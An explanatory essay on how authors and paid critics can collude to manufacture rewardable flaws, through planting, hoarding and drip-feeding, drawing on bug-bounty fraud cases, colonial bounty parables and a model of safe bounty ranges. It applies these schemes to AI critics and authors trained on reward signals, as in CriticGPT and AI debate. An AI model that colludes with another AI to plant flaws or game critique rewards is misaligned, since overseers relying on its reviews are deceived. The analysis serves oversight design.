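# Collusion between authors and paid critics to manufacture rewardable flaws

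## What goes wrong when critics are paid for each flaw they find?

Authors and paid critics can collude to cheat whoever pays for the criticism. Many organisations pay people to look for faults in work before relying on it. Software companies, for instance, pay outsiders who report security holes. If the payment grows with the number of faults, the maker of the work can add some deliberately, let a friend report them and split the money. A critic can also cheat alone, by keeping quiet about a real fault until the reward for it rises. Both problems could also arise in AI, since developers now use AI systems to check the output of other AI systems.

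The *author* produces the work under review, such as code, a plan or a computation. The *critic* earns a reward by reporting flaws in it. Either can be a person or an AI system. The *overseer* provides the reward and relies on the criticism to decide whether to accept the work. The *bounty* is the reward for each confirmed flaw. It can be money or, for an AI system in training, a reward signal (the numerical score that training pushes the system to increase).

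### Why an overseer would pay for criticism

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for a plan to move all patient records to new servers over one weekend. The plan has 200 steps, and the manager, who is not an engineer, can't tell whether it would work. Then a critic points out that step 140 wipes the old pharmacy server and that no earlier step copies the pharmacy's records. Finding the flaw took someone who understood all 200 steps, but the manager can check the claim in a few minutes by searching the plan for the word "pharmacy".

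*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, builds on this gap between finding and checking. One of its toy tasks shows the gap clearly. The author gets a logical formula made of many clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. The critic only has to name one clause that fails, which anyone can confirm by reading that clause. On a more natural task, summarising what a text says about a topic, people who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided.

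In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. It caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. Checking a flaw is often easier than finding it, but McAleese and colleagues warned that reviewers may struggle to judge a critique that makes an obscure claim.

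By 2026, AI reviewers were common in software projects. Of the 207 projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), 46% had adopted them gradually, 22% had moved quickly to large language models and 32% had moved quickly to AI agents. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covers 54,713 review comments that the coding agents Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 Python repositories. Projects add AI reviewers mainly because there is more code than people can read, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Developers still trust human reviewers more. They adopted 56.5% of the changes that humans suggested and a significantly smaller share of those that AI agents suggested.

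A reviewing tool of this kind is rewarded during training rather than paid for each comment. For CriticGPT, contractors rated sample critiques, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and training then pushed the critic towards critiques with high predicted ratings. The reward was not a fixed amount per bug, since the contractors ranked overall quality. But they also scored whether a critique caught a known bug, so a critic that caught more of them would probably earn a higher reward.

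A fixed fee would be simpler than paying for each flaw, but it gives the critic little reason to look hard, and the overseer can't see how hard anyone looked. A bounty on each flaw deals with that problem, but it also makes flaws worth money to the people who report them.

### Planting, hoarding and drip-feeding

Say the hospital manager pays critics $100 and docks the author $40 for each confirmed flaw. The $40 is the *author's penalty*, which is whatever the author loses when the overseer confirms a flaw in its work.

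In the first scheme the author leaves out the pharmacy copy on purpose. The gap is now a *planted flaw*: a real defect that the author puts in so that someone can report it for a bounty. The author tells an *allied critic*, who either shares the proceeds with the author or is the author under another name. The critic reports step 140, the manager confirms the problem, and $100 changes hands. If arranging all this cost the pair $10 in time and trouble, their *joint gain* is the critic's bounty minus the author's penalty and the cost of the scheme:

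$100 − $40 − $10 = $50.

The manager has paid $100 to get the plan that an honest author would have delivered. She may also think the review was thorough, although the critic never looked at the other 199 steps. The pair's main risk is that an *independent critic*, one with no link to the author, may report the gap first. That critic then gets the bounty and the pair lose $50, so whether planting flaws is profitable on average depends partly on how likely this is.

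*Hoarding* doesn't require the author's help. A critic reads the plan honestly and finds that step 90 restarts the medication system in the middle of the night shift's drug round. The bounty is $100, but the manager has said she will raise it to $250 in the last week before sign-off. The critic waits to report the flaw, and makes an extra $150 if nobody else reports it first. Meanwhile, other staff keep preparing for the weekend using a plan that contains the bad step.

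*Drip-feeding* is when a critic releases held findings one at a time, or splits one finding into several, to raise the total payment. Suppose a critic earns $100 per reported flaw, and the author set one clock to the wrong time zone, which causes errors in four steps of the plan. The critic earns $100 by reporting the mistake once, but $400 by submitting four reports, spaced out so that they look unrelated. A critic can also earn more by spacing out findings that really are separate. Suppose the manager adds $50 for each round of review and orders another round whenever the last one found a flaw. A critic who has found three flaws makes $400 by reporting them all at once and $500 by reporting one per round, including $50 for a final round that finds nothing.

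### Three failures that look similar

The most familiar complaint about paid critics is that they report flaws that don't exist or hardly matter. AI critics often do this. McAleese and colleagues tracked nitpicks and "hallucinated" bugs, which the critic had made up, and found both more often in longer critiques. In the hospital's case, a critic might claim that the plan has no step for telling the wards about the move, when step 12 covers it. An overseer who checks before paying will reject that report. A planted flaw, a hoarded flaw and each fragment of a split finding would pass the same check, because there is a real defect behind each of them.

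An author can also pay a critic to say nothing. Suppose the manager would cancel the author's $5,000 contract if she learned about step 140. The author would gain by paying the critic $500 to keep quiet, and the critic would earn more than the $100 bounty. Planting flaws requires a penalty that is small relative to the bounty, while buying silence requires a large one and leaves the manager with too few reports instead of too many. If she raises the author's penalty to discourage planting, she gives the author more reason to buy the critic's silence.

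A person can also create a problem alone and collect money for fixing it, as when a repairman breaks windows at night. He has no partner who might talk or keep the money, and nobody hired him to make the windows, so there is no fee to dock. An author who reports a flaw in its own work under a false name is in a similar position, but the overseer commissioned the work and can charge the author for its defects.

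### Why confirming the flaw is not enough

Paying only for flaws that turn out to be real discourages critics from inventing flaws, but it does almost nothing to stop authors from planting real ones. The manager who checks step 140 can confirm that the pharmacy records would be lost. She can't tell whether the author omitted them by mistake or on purpose, because the plan would read the same either way.

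Requiring stricter proof of each flaw doesn't help much, and may even favour colluding critics. They know exactly where the flaw is and what it would do, so they can submit a perfect report, while honest critics often have suspicions that are hard to demonstrate.

CriticGPT's training included a harmless version of this collusion. To get hard examples with known answers, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then describe each bug as if they had just caught it in review. The contractors did the work of both the colluding author and the critic, producing genuine bugs with accurate reports. The researchers then trained models to distinguish the altered code from the untouched code. Small models struggled, and performance improved steadily with size. The origin of a flaw may therefore leave some trace in the work, though an overseer would not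 see it just by confirming the bug.

The contractors also had access to an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug at least once in three tries. This made the bugs noticeably harder for other AI critics and the research team to find. A dishonest author has good reason to run the same test, because the allied critic can safely claim the reward for a flaw that independent critics tend to miss.

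### Cobras and rats

The standard example of a bounty that worsens the problem it was meant to solve is a story about cobras in colonial Delhi. In the usual telling, the British rulers offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents began farming cobras to collect it. When the government found out, it cancelled the scheme, and the farmers released their now worthless snakes, which left Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001.

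No contemporary record of the cobra farms has come to light, though the bounties were real. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* is the fullest search, drawing on newspapers and government papers from British India. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in the south, began paying two annas for each venomous snake, and within a year it had paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it halved the rate and limited the reward to cobras. That September a London newspaper mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but doubted it because the scrubland had so many wild snakes to catch. By 1877 the government of Bombay was opposing higher rewards, arguing that they would "put a premium on breeding", but it cited no cases.

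Experts at the time doubted that people were breeding snakes for the reward. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that this was "highly improbable", and that as far as its secretary knew the cobra had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour came from villagers who picked up wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and worth a reward. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office who strongly supported bounties, argued in 1891 that venomous snakes take so long to grow that breeding them "would never pay".

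Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group, would like the phrase retired, and a lack of records can't prove that nobody raised cobras. But Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, also reported little evidence for the story, and the economist Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails*, had seen nothing to suggest that it happened. The cobra farms are best treated as a parable.

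Debroy did accept a similar story about rats, which archival records support. In the mid-1990s the historian Michael Vann was working through French colonial records in Aix-en-Provence when he found a file on the destruction of animals in Hanoi. It held about a hundred forms with daily counts of dead rats from the spring and summer of 1902. Brown rats had moved into the modern sewers the French had built in their part of the city, and doctors had just learned that rat fleas spread plague. Vann told the economics radio show Freakonomics that the authorities first hired Vietnamese exterminators to go down into the sewers. The recorded kill reached 20,114 on 12 June, but the rats kept coming.

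So the city offered everyone a bounty of one cent per rat, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, and asked only for the tail because officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. People turned in large numbers of tails. After about three months, Vann said in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), the authorities discovered rats without tails running around on the edge of the city. They later found rat farms in suburban villages and a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam.

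The timing of the bounty and the rat counts are uncertain. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini's interview with Vann, the public bounty seems to start in April, after the sewer workers went on strike. The radio version puts it after the exterminators' best days, in which case the famous count of 20,114 has nothing to do with farmed tails. Vann also told Franceschini that the colony's figures, including those for dead rats, were guesses, so any firm claim that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with is hard to believe. The evidence for the farms and the smuggling doesn't depend on those counts.

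People in Hanoi used several tricks at once. Some cut off a rat's tail and let the rat go, which is close to a false report because the tail was supposed to stand for a dead rat. Others smuggled in rats that were real but had never been a problem in Hanoi. Rat farming comes closest to planting flaws, since people raised real rats for the reward and handed in genuine tails as proof. An official could not tell from a tail where the rat had been raised, and had to visit the villages to find out.

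The Hanoi case had no separate author and critic, since the same villager could raise the rat and hand in its tail. The city had not hired him to produce anything and had no fee to cut when a rat turned up, and he did not have to trust a partner to share the one-cent bounty. The rat farms are good evidence that people will manufacture what a bounty pays for, but they provide little evidence about whether an author who stands to lose from each flaw would collude with the critic who gains from it. Workplaces and rewards for catching criminals are better places to look for evidence of that.

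## Have authors and critics been caught manufacturing flaws for rewards?

There doesn't seem to be a publicly confirmed case of an engineer planting a bug so that an outside partner could collect a bounty on it. The closest match is a story about an unnamed software team, and it may not be true. Courts have, however, convicted a programmer who planted faults in his own work and a negotiator who secretly helped the criminals he was supposed to bargain with.

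### The Defect Black Market

*The Defect Black Market*, a 2008 Visual Studio Magazine article by Alex Papadimoulis, the publisher of a website about software disasters called The Daily WTF, describes a midsize warehousing and transport company in Northern California that was overhauling its logistics software. To raise quality, the chief technology officer (CTO) announced that whenever a tester found a bug and a programmer fixed it, each would get a $10 bonus. The programmers were the authors here, the testers were the critics and the CTO was the overseer.

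The bonus seems to have worked for the first few days. Testers checked everything twice and programmers worked through lunch. They each made an extra $30 to $40 on the first day and an average of $50 on the second. By the fourth day the testers could find only a handful of bugs, however often they repeated their tests, and programmers sat reloading the list of unassigned bugs to grab whatever appeared.

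That day, almost all the programmers went to lunch with testers instead of their usual teammates. In the afternoon, the programmers stopped hunting for old bugs and began reworking existing code and adding features. The testers soon found small, obscure bugs in the new code that a programmer could easily overlook, and the programmers fixed them just as quickly. Average earnings for the day were $120, or twelve bugs per person, compared with three or four on the first day.

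A programmer called Damon held out until a tester proposed that he put two small errors in the code that validated senders' addresses. Writing "or" instead of "and" would make at least eight tests fail, and using the original address instead of the validated one would make six more fail. Each failed test would count as a bug, and the two errors would earn each of them $140. Damon wrote most of the code, hesitated over the "and", and went for a walk around the office, where a colleague told him that the CTO was cancelling the bonus.

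The tester's plan combined planting flaws with splitting them into multiple reports, since eight of the fourteen reports would have had a single cause. The plan also suggests why an author might want a critic's advice as well as the critic's name on the report. Damon could have broken the code on his own, but the tester knew which mistakes would make the most tests fail.

The scheme had an unusual weakness, which is that it paid the author too. In the hospital example from earlier, the author lost $40 for each confirmed flaw. Damon would have gained $10, so his penalty was minus $10, and the joint gain on each planted bug was:

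$10 − (−$10) − cost = $20 − cost.

The collusion took a few minutes of work, and the partners didn't have to trust each other with money because the company paid each of them directly. So even if the story is entirely true, it shows collusion under nearly the easiest conditions possible.

It's hard to say how much of the story is true. Papadimoulis named no company and gave only Damon's first name. The magazine was also offering readers $100 for each such story it printed, which may have encouraged them to invent or exaggerate. The timeline is slightly inconsistent too, since Damon gives in to temptation on the sixth day of a scheme that supposedly lasted five.

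### The Dilbert version

Readers who commented on the story at The Daily WTF recognised the plot. One quoted *The Dilbert Principle*, by the cartoonist Scott Adams, in which a manager offers testers $20 for each bug they find and programmers $20 for each bug they fix, and "an underground economy in 'bugs' springs up instantly". The manager reconsiders after one employee makes $1,700 in the first week, which would take 85 bugs. Other readers remembered the idea from a *Dilbert* cartoon in which the programmer Wally hears about a bonus for bugs and says he is going to write himself a new minivan.

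In both accounts, the two sides receive equal payments, a black market appears almost at once, and a manager backs down after about a week. Papadimoulis may have printed a retelling of Adams's story that a reader sent in. Both accounts could also go back to one real office, or several companies could have made the same mistake, which would not be surprising because the idea sounds natural to a manager. One commenter had already heard the story several times, about other companies and another industry. Counting the magazine and the book as two independent sources would be a mistake.

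In *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009), Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows engineer at Microsoft, also treated the tale as one everybody had probably heard. He gave no example of a company where it had happened, but he did describe an experiment of his own.

### When the money comes from the author

Sometime in the 1990s, Chen began paying testers out of his own pocket for each bug they found in his code that he then fixed. Better bugs earned more, which discouraged testers from going after trivial ones. The project was small, and he thinks he paid a few dozen rewards.

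If Chen paid a tester $10 for a bug, he lost what the tester gained, so planting one would have earned the pair nothing and wasted their time. The temptation was instead to deny real bugs. Chen could have avoided paying by marking a bug as invalid or as something he had decided not to fix. He liked to think he made those decisions on technical merit, but he didn't rely entirely on his own honesty, because the tester could see how he had marked the bug and could reopen it.

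Nobody seems to have cheated, but the experiment's conditions favored honesty. Chen was both author and overseer, so he and a tester had no third party to take money from. He was also dealing with colleagues, over small sums, in an arrangement he had chosen himself.

An anonymous commenter on The Daily WTF described a version for a whole team and said it had worked. The project set aside a pot of money, say 20,000. Testers drew a premium from the pot for each defect they found, and the programmers got whatever was left at the end, so as a group they lost exactly what the testers gained.

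A single programmer would have lost much less. Suppose ten programmers share the remainder equally and each defect pays $100. A programmer who plants one loses $10 of his share, his nine colleagues lose $90 between them, and his friend in testing collects $100. Together the pair gain $90, minus the cost of the scheme. A shared penalty makes honest colleagues pay for most of the fraud, though it also gives them a reason to watch each other's code. The commenter didn't say how many programmers were on the project or whether anyone had looked for planted bugs.

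*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a security contest for programmers that also set the two sides against each other. Some teams wrote a program and others tried to find bugs in it. Contestants formed their own teams and could take part remotely, so the organisers could not monitor who was talking to whom and relied on the scoring instead. Each bug found took points from the builders and gave points to the breakers, so a build-it team would lose points by revealing a bug and a break-it team would miss out on points by concealing one. The organisers concluded that neither side had a reason to help the other.

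That is right for points, but points may matter more to one team than to another. A build-it team with no chance of a prize loses little when its score falls. If its friends on a break-it team are close to winning money, it could feed them bugs and ask for a share. The organisers saw a similar problem among builders, because two build-it teams could help each other and both win when there is more than one prize. They used automated tools and judges to catch teams that shared code, but admitted they didn't know how to detect teams that had privately tested each other's programs before submitting them. The scoring rules are therefore good evidence that the organisers took collusion seriously, but little evidence of how often contestants tried it.

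### The engineer with a friend outside

Security bounties usually go to people outside the company, which makes collusion harder to arrange than it was in Damon's office. An engineer who plants a bug gets no bounty and has to trust the outsider to share theirs. But the reward for a single security hole can be far more than $10.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) gave an early account of this risk while examining Stuart Schechter's proposal for a market in security flaws. A company would offer a reward to the first person who reported a new flaw in its product, raise the reward until somebody claimed it, and then start again from a low figure. If a large reward went unclaimed for a long time, customers could take that as a sign that the product was hard to break into.

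Ozment objected that Schechter had largely ignored collusion between employees and testers. An engineer who worked on the product could create subtle vulnerabilities and have an outside tester report them, and both would profit. Companies already faced a similar danger, since a competitor could pay an engineer to insert a defect or a back door. But Ozment thought that the market for vulnerabilities would create more opportunities for collusion and make it easier to arrange. That seems right, because an engineer who wants to sell a back door to a rival has to find a buyer who is willing to break the law, whereas a company with a bounty programme publicly offers to buy flaws in its own product, and the tester's report looks legitimate.

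He suggested paying engineers for the quality of their work, so that they would have something to lose, and using contractual or legal penalties and undercover stings. He doubted that these measures could eliminate the risk. He argued from incentives and did not cite a case in which an engineer had manufactured flaws for a reward.

Ozment also considered what would happen if the company itself were dishonest. It could plant bugs in its own product, or leave known ones unfixed, and have a stand-in report them. The company would then be paying the bounty to itself, and it would save the bounties it would otherwise have to pay to honest testers.

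Suppose the company has promised to keep its programme open until testers have claimed a certain amount, and then loses interest. The stand-in can report bugs until the money runs out, and the company can close the programme without openly breaking its promise. The company could also use the stand-in to lower a reward that has climbed too high. In one of Ozment's examples, the reward starts at $100 and reaches $436 after two weeks without a report. A report from the stand-in would return it to $100. Or the company could advertise a large opening reward to attract testers, then have the stand-in claim it before they do.

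In all of these variations, the overseer is the cheat, and the victims are independent critics who spend time looking for flaws in the hope of a reward that the company plans to take back. Ozment thought that a company that cared about its reputation would usually find the trick unattractive. Each planted bug would publicly count against a product that the market was meant to show was secure. An independent tester might find the bug first, and the company would then have to pay. The company would also have to plant its bugs before release, which takes foresight, or add them in later updates, where testers might notice that the updates were suspiciously bad.

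Lowering the reward might not save much money, because a tester who has found a bug and is holding out for $400 will probably just wait for the reward to climb again. Ozment wanted an independent agent to hold the prize money. The stand-in would then have to identify himself to the agent, and the company would have to explain the returning cash to its accountants. But he saw no real defence against a company that no longer cared about its reputation.

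### The HackerOne insider

The best-known insider fraud in bug bounty programmes involved stolen reports, not planted flaws. HackerOne runs these programmes for other companies. Outside researchers report security flaws, HackerOne's staff sort the reports, and the client pays for the ones that matter. In 2022 one staff member read researchers' confidential reports and sent the same flaws to clients again, anonymously and outside the platform, in the hope of a second bounty. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June, according to The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022). The Stack (2022) reported that the employee contacted seven customers, and some of them paid, according to TechRadar's *HackerOne employee stole bug reports and collected the bounties*.

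A customer's complaint on 22 June exposed the fraud. According to HackerOne's account, quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022), the anonymous sender had used intimidating language and reported a flaw similar to one already submitted through the platform. The customer doubted that this was a coincidence, although researchers often find the same flaw independently and The Stack noted that HackerOne regards such duplicates as common. HackerOne identified the employee and cut off access within a day, then dismissed the person on 30 June. It was still considering whether to pursue a criminal case when the news came out.

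The flaws were real, and Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* pointed out that other researchers had found them. The clients' programmers had made ordinary mistakes, honest critics had reported them, and someone on the overseer's side stole the findings. The news reports all rely on HackerOne's own investigation, but HackerOne had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

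The case is still relevant to planted flaws because it shows that an insider could use a false name to collect money from companies that the insider's own employer served. Investigators were lucky that the employee wrote threatening messages and that the customer had an earlier report to compare with the new one. An engineer who planted a flaw could have a partner report it politely, and if they moved quickly, there would be no earlier report to match.

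### The Siemens spreadsheets

The strongest evidence that an author will plant flaws for money is the case of David Tinley, a contract employee who designed spreadsheet-based programs for Siemens at its site in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. From about 2014 until May 2016, he put "logic bombs" into them, hidden code that causes damage when some condition is met. Tinley's made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens didn't know why they were failing and had to bring Tinley in to fix them, according to the Justice Department's *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs* (2019).

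SecurityWeek, drawing on a report by the legal news service Law360, identified the programs as spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders. Signorini wrote in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in logic bomb case* that they broke down about every three months. A password kept other people from looking inside. In May 2016 the spreadsheets failed while Tinley was out of town, so he gave Siemens staff the password, and they found the code.

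Tinley pleaded guilty in July 2019 to intentionally damaging a protected computer. In December a federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release and fined him $7,500, according to the Justice Department's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). He also paid Siemens $42,000 for a full review of its systems.

Tinley pleaded guilty and the code was available to examine, but the two sides still disagreed about what it was for. His lawyer told the court that Tinley had added it to display messages when employees used the programs incorrectly, which is hard to reconcile with code that waited for a date. Still, the case shows how easily an author can offer an innocent reason for strange code, and a misplaced "and" like Damon's wouldn't need one.

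Tinley was an author, since Siemens had hired him to write the programs he sabotaged, whereas the repairman breaks other people's windows at night. He didn't need a critic to report the flaws, because the programs failed in front of their users and Siemens paid him for repairs instead of paying a bounty on each flaw. As long as Siemens thought the breakdowns were accidents, he lost nothing and got more work.

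### False names and real partners

Unlike Tinley's fraud, a partnership between an author and a critic requires someone to present the flaw as an independent outsider's finding, and the two to trust each other. Two other criminal cases offer evidence on these points, although neither involved a bounty.

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York technology company that paid him nearly $250,000 a year. In December 2020 he used his administrator access to steal gigabytes of the company's data, and he altered logs and file names to hide his tracks and make colleagues look responsible. The company assigned him to the team responding to the breach. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, offering in return to give back the data and reveal a "backdoor" into the company's systems.

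He was offering his employer a security finding under a false name while being paid to investigate the same incident. The company refused, and he published some of the files. After FBI agents searched his home in March 2021, he posed as a whistleblower and planted false news stories about the breach, and the company's share price fell by about 20%. He was sentenced to six years in prison and ordered to pay almost $1.6 million in restitution (Justice Department, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, 2023).

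Sharp comes close to an author who acts as his own allied critic, but there may have been no flaw to report. Prosecutors described the backdoor as "purported", and Sharp had got in with credentials from his job. Unlike a typical bounty hunter, he also held stolen files and was threatening the company.

Angelo Martino worked for a firm that helps victims of ransomware, which is software that attackers use to lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. His job was to negotiate with the attackers. From April 2023, the operators of a ransomware called BlackCat paid him to tell them the negotiating positions of five clients, so that the operators could push each ransom as high as possible.

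Martino also used BlackCat to attack more victims with two other security professionals, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg. One victim paid about $1.2 million in bitcoin, and the three men split their share equally and laundered it. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims* reports that a court sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison in July 2026. Martin and Goldberg had each received 48 months in May. Authorities have seized $10 million in assets from Martino.

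Nobody planted a flaw for a critic to find, and unlike in a bounty scheme, the victims paid the attackers, who shared the money with the adviser. But the group managed to divide large sums over several months, even though criminals can't enforce their agreements. Trust between partners is therefore an obstacle to author–critic collusion, but one that people who work in security can evidently overcome when enough money is involved.

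### Why a planted bug might never come to light

If someone has committed the fraud that Ozment described, the case could be in an obscure court file, or it could have ended in a quiet dismissal. A 2018 talk by Katie Moussouris, who had helped Microsoft set up one of the first big bounty programmes, is weak evidence that no famous example existed by then. She warned that developers might be tempted to add bugs to their own code, or at least not fix them. According to TechTarget's *Moussouris*, she illustrated this with a 1995 *Dilbert* cartoon rather than a real case. She would have been well placed to know of one, but she filled the talk with jokes from popular culture, so the choice may not mean much.

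A planted bug can pass for an honest mistake, like the gap at step 140 of the hospital plan. Tinley used a hidden trigger, which is unusual enough to look suspicious once someone finds it. An engineer who plants a bug for a bounty doesn't need a trigger, because their partner can report the bug at any time.

The best evidence of collusion would be a connection between the author and the critic, which would be found in their messages and bank accounts. The people who run bounty programmes often know little about who is reporting to them. Some cryptocurrency companies hold open contests to check their code, and *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) described contest platforms with uneven identity checks where one person could in theory profit by using several accounts. The *Code of Professional Conduct* of one such platform, Code4rena, forbids multiple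 accounts and tells participants to declare conflicts of interest, but a pair who have planted a bug are very unlikely to declare their connection.

Tinley and the HackerOne employee also gave their victims many chances to catch them. Tinley's spreadsheets kept failing for around two years, and the HackerOne employee approached seven companies in under three months. A pair who planted one bug, collected one bounty and stopped would be much harder to notice. The known cases are probably a poor sample of attempted frauds, because greedy and careless people are more likely to be caught.

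Another possibility is that the fraud is rare because the reward doesn't justify the risk. On Sharp's salary, half of a $10,000 bounty is about a week's pay. Few engineers would risk their career and a criminal record for that, even if their employer charged them nothing for ordinary bugs. A badly paid contractor, or anyone who could plant a flaw worth a million dollars, would have more reason to take the risk.

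### How close the cases come

An exact match would involve an author who planted a real flaw in commissioned work, a separate critic who knew about it, and an overseer who paid the critic for reporting it and imposed some penalty on the author. The table lists the closest matches first.

| Case | Source of the flaw | Who reported it | Reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect Black Market | Programmers, on purpose | Testers who were in on it | $10 each per bug | Anecdote in Visual Studio Magazine, much like Adams's |
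| Siemens spreadsheets | Tinley, on purpose | Nobody; users saw the failures | Pay for repairs | Guilty plea |
| Sharp's ransom demand | Sharp caused the breach; the backdoor may not have existed | Sharp, as an anonymous hacker | 50 bitcoin, which the company refused to pay | Guilty plea |
| Martino and BlackCat | No planted flaw; the attackers caused the harm | Nobody | Payments from the attackers and a share of a ransom | Guilty plea |
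| HackerOne insider | Other people's honest mistakes | Researchers, then the insider | Second bounties | HackerOne's own investigation |

The order below Tinley is debatable. Someone who cares most about partnership could put Martino above Sharp, and someone who wants a case with a real bug bounty could move the HackerOne insider up. The Hanoi rat farmers would go just below Tinley. They produced real nuisances for a real bounty, but nobody had commissioned work from them.

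The case closest to this kind of collusion has the weakest evidence, and each well-documented case lacks the author, the critic or the bounty. None of the overseers charged the author for each flaw found. The CTO in California paid for flaws instead, and Siemens paid Tinley to repair his own sabotage. These cases make it plausible that people will plant flaws when they aren't charged for them. They don't show how large a bounty would have to be to tempt an author who loses money on every flaw.

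## How large can the reward be before planting a flaw pays?

In the hospital example, the pair gains $50 from a planted flaw if their own critic reports it first and loses $50 if an independent critic does, so they break even on average when the two outcomes are equally likely.

The manager could stop this by cutting the bounty or raising the penalty. But if she goes too far, the author will do better by paying the critic to keep quiet about real mistakes. The bounty has to fall between two limits, which we can find with simple algebra.

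### The two limits

Let R be the bounty and P the author's penalty, which the author pays no matter who reports the flaw. Let c be the cost of planting a flaw, including the colluding pair's expected loss from punishment (a 1% chance of losing $1,000 counts as $10). Let q be the chance that an independent critic reports the flaw first.

If the pair plant a flaw, they collect R with probability 1 − q, but they lose P and c in every case. Their average joint gain is

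(1 − q)R − P − c,

so planting pays when R is greater than (P + c)/(1 − q).

Suppose the author made an honest mistake and a critic has found it. If the critic reports it, the critic gains R and the author loses P, so together they net R − P. If the critic stays silent, an independent critic may still find the flaw, which costs the author qP on average. The pair prefer silence when −qP is greater than R − P, which means R is less than (1 − q)P. The author can then pay the critic more than the bounty and still expect to lose less than P.

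A bounty deters both schemes if it lies between the limits:

(1 − q)P ≤ R ≤ (P + c)/(1 − q).

The table shows the limits when planting a flaw costs $10.

| Author's penalty | Chance that an independent critic reports first | Smallest safe bounty | Largest safe bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | $100 | $110 |
| $100 | 50% | $50 | $220 |
| $100 | 90% | $10 | $1,100 |
| $0 | 0% | $0 | $10 |
| $0 | 50% | $0 | $20 |

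With no independent critics, the manager has only $10 of room. If planting were free, she would have none, and the only safe bounty would be exactly $100, the same as the penalty. A bounty equal to the penalty is safe in every row because it moves money from the author to the critic and leaves the pair no richer. An overseer who can't estimate q or c can therefore still set R equal to P. In AI debate, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue and one wins at the other's expense, so the pair also gains nothing overall.

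When the author faces no penalty, even a small bounty is tempting. The programmers in the Defect Black Market were in this position or a slightly better one, since the company paid them for each bug too.

Independent critics widen the safe range at both ends, because they take bounties away from planters and expose flaws that another critic has agreed to ignore. But the table slightly overstates this benefit by using the same q for both schemes. An allied critic knows where the planted flaw is and can report it on the first day, whereas a silent critic's scheme fails if anyone finds the flaw while the work is in use. If independent critics have a 50% chance of eventually finding a flaw but only a 10% chance of reporting it before the ally does, the safe range is $50 to $122, not $50 to $220.

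### When the author pays the bounty

In Raymond Chen's experiment at Microsoft, R equalled P because he paid the testers with his own money. The apparent lack of cheating fits the model but supports it only weakly, because the stakes were so small.

His loss also matched the reward for every bug, because it rose whenever he paid more for a better one. A company that varies the bounty but charges a flat penalty loses this protection. Suppose it pays $20 for a trivial bug and $500 for a serious one, and fines the author $100 for either. With no independent critics, an author and critic working together can make $400 by planting a serious bug, less the cost of the scheme, and save $80 by not reporting a trivial one. Both schemes can be profitable even if the average bounty looks reasonable.

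In the model, the overseer decides which flaws are real, so Chen's temptation to dismiss valid reports doesn't arise. If an author can get away with dismissing four valid reports in five, a $10 bounty is worth only $2 on average to an honest tester, who may stop looking. Chen's testers could reopen a bug, but on a larger project with more money at stake, someone other than the author should probably decide which reports are valid.

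### Outbidding the author

The lower limit is closely related to a well-known result by the economist Jean Tirole, who in 1986 modelled a firm in which an owner relies on a supervisor for information about a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that the worker would pay them to hide. To prevent such a bribe, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would. With no independent critics, the lower limit is the same condition, that R must be at least P.

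Real reward programmes often fall far short of it. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) reports that two American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips, if those penalties exceed $1 million. If R is 30% of P, a guilty company gains by buying the whistleblower's silence unless the chance that someone else will expose it is at least 70%. If R is 10% of P, that chance has to be at least 90%. In one version of the paper's model, employees can easily complain inside the company first, and the reward then has to exceed the company's whole fine to stop managers from buying them off.

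The regulators nevertheless consider these programmes a success. One reason may be that a company often doesn't know which employee is about to report it. Buying silence can also lead to further punishment. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) includes this punishment in its model of officers who take bribes from offenders. Suppose an offender faces a $10,000 fine, and the authorities catch one bribe in ten and fine each side $10,000. Together, the two then expect to pay $2,000 in fines if they make a deal, so a reward of $8,000 is enough to make the officer report the offence. A manager who punishes secret payments between authors and critics can lower her smallest safe bounty in the same way.

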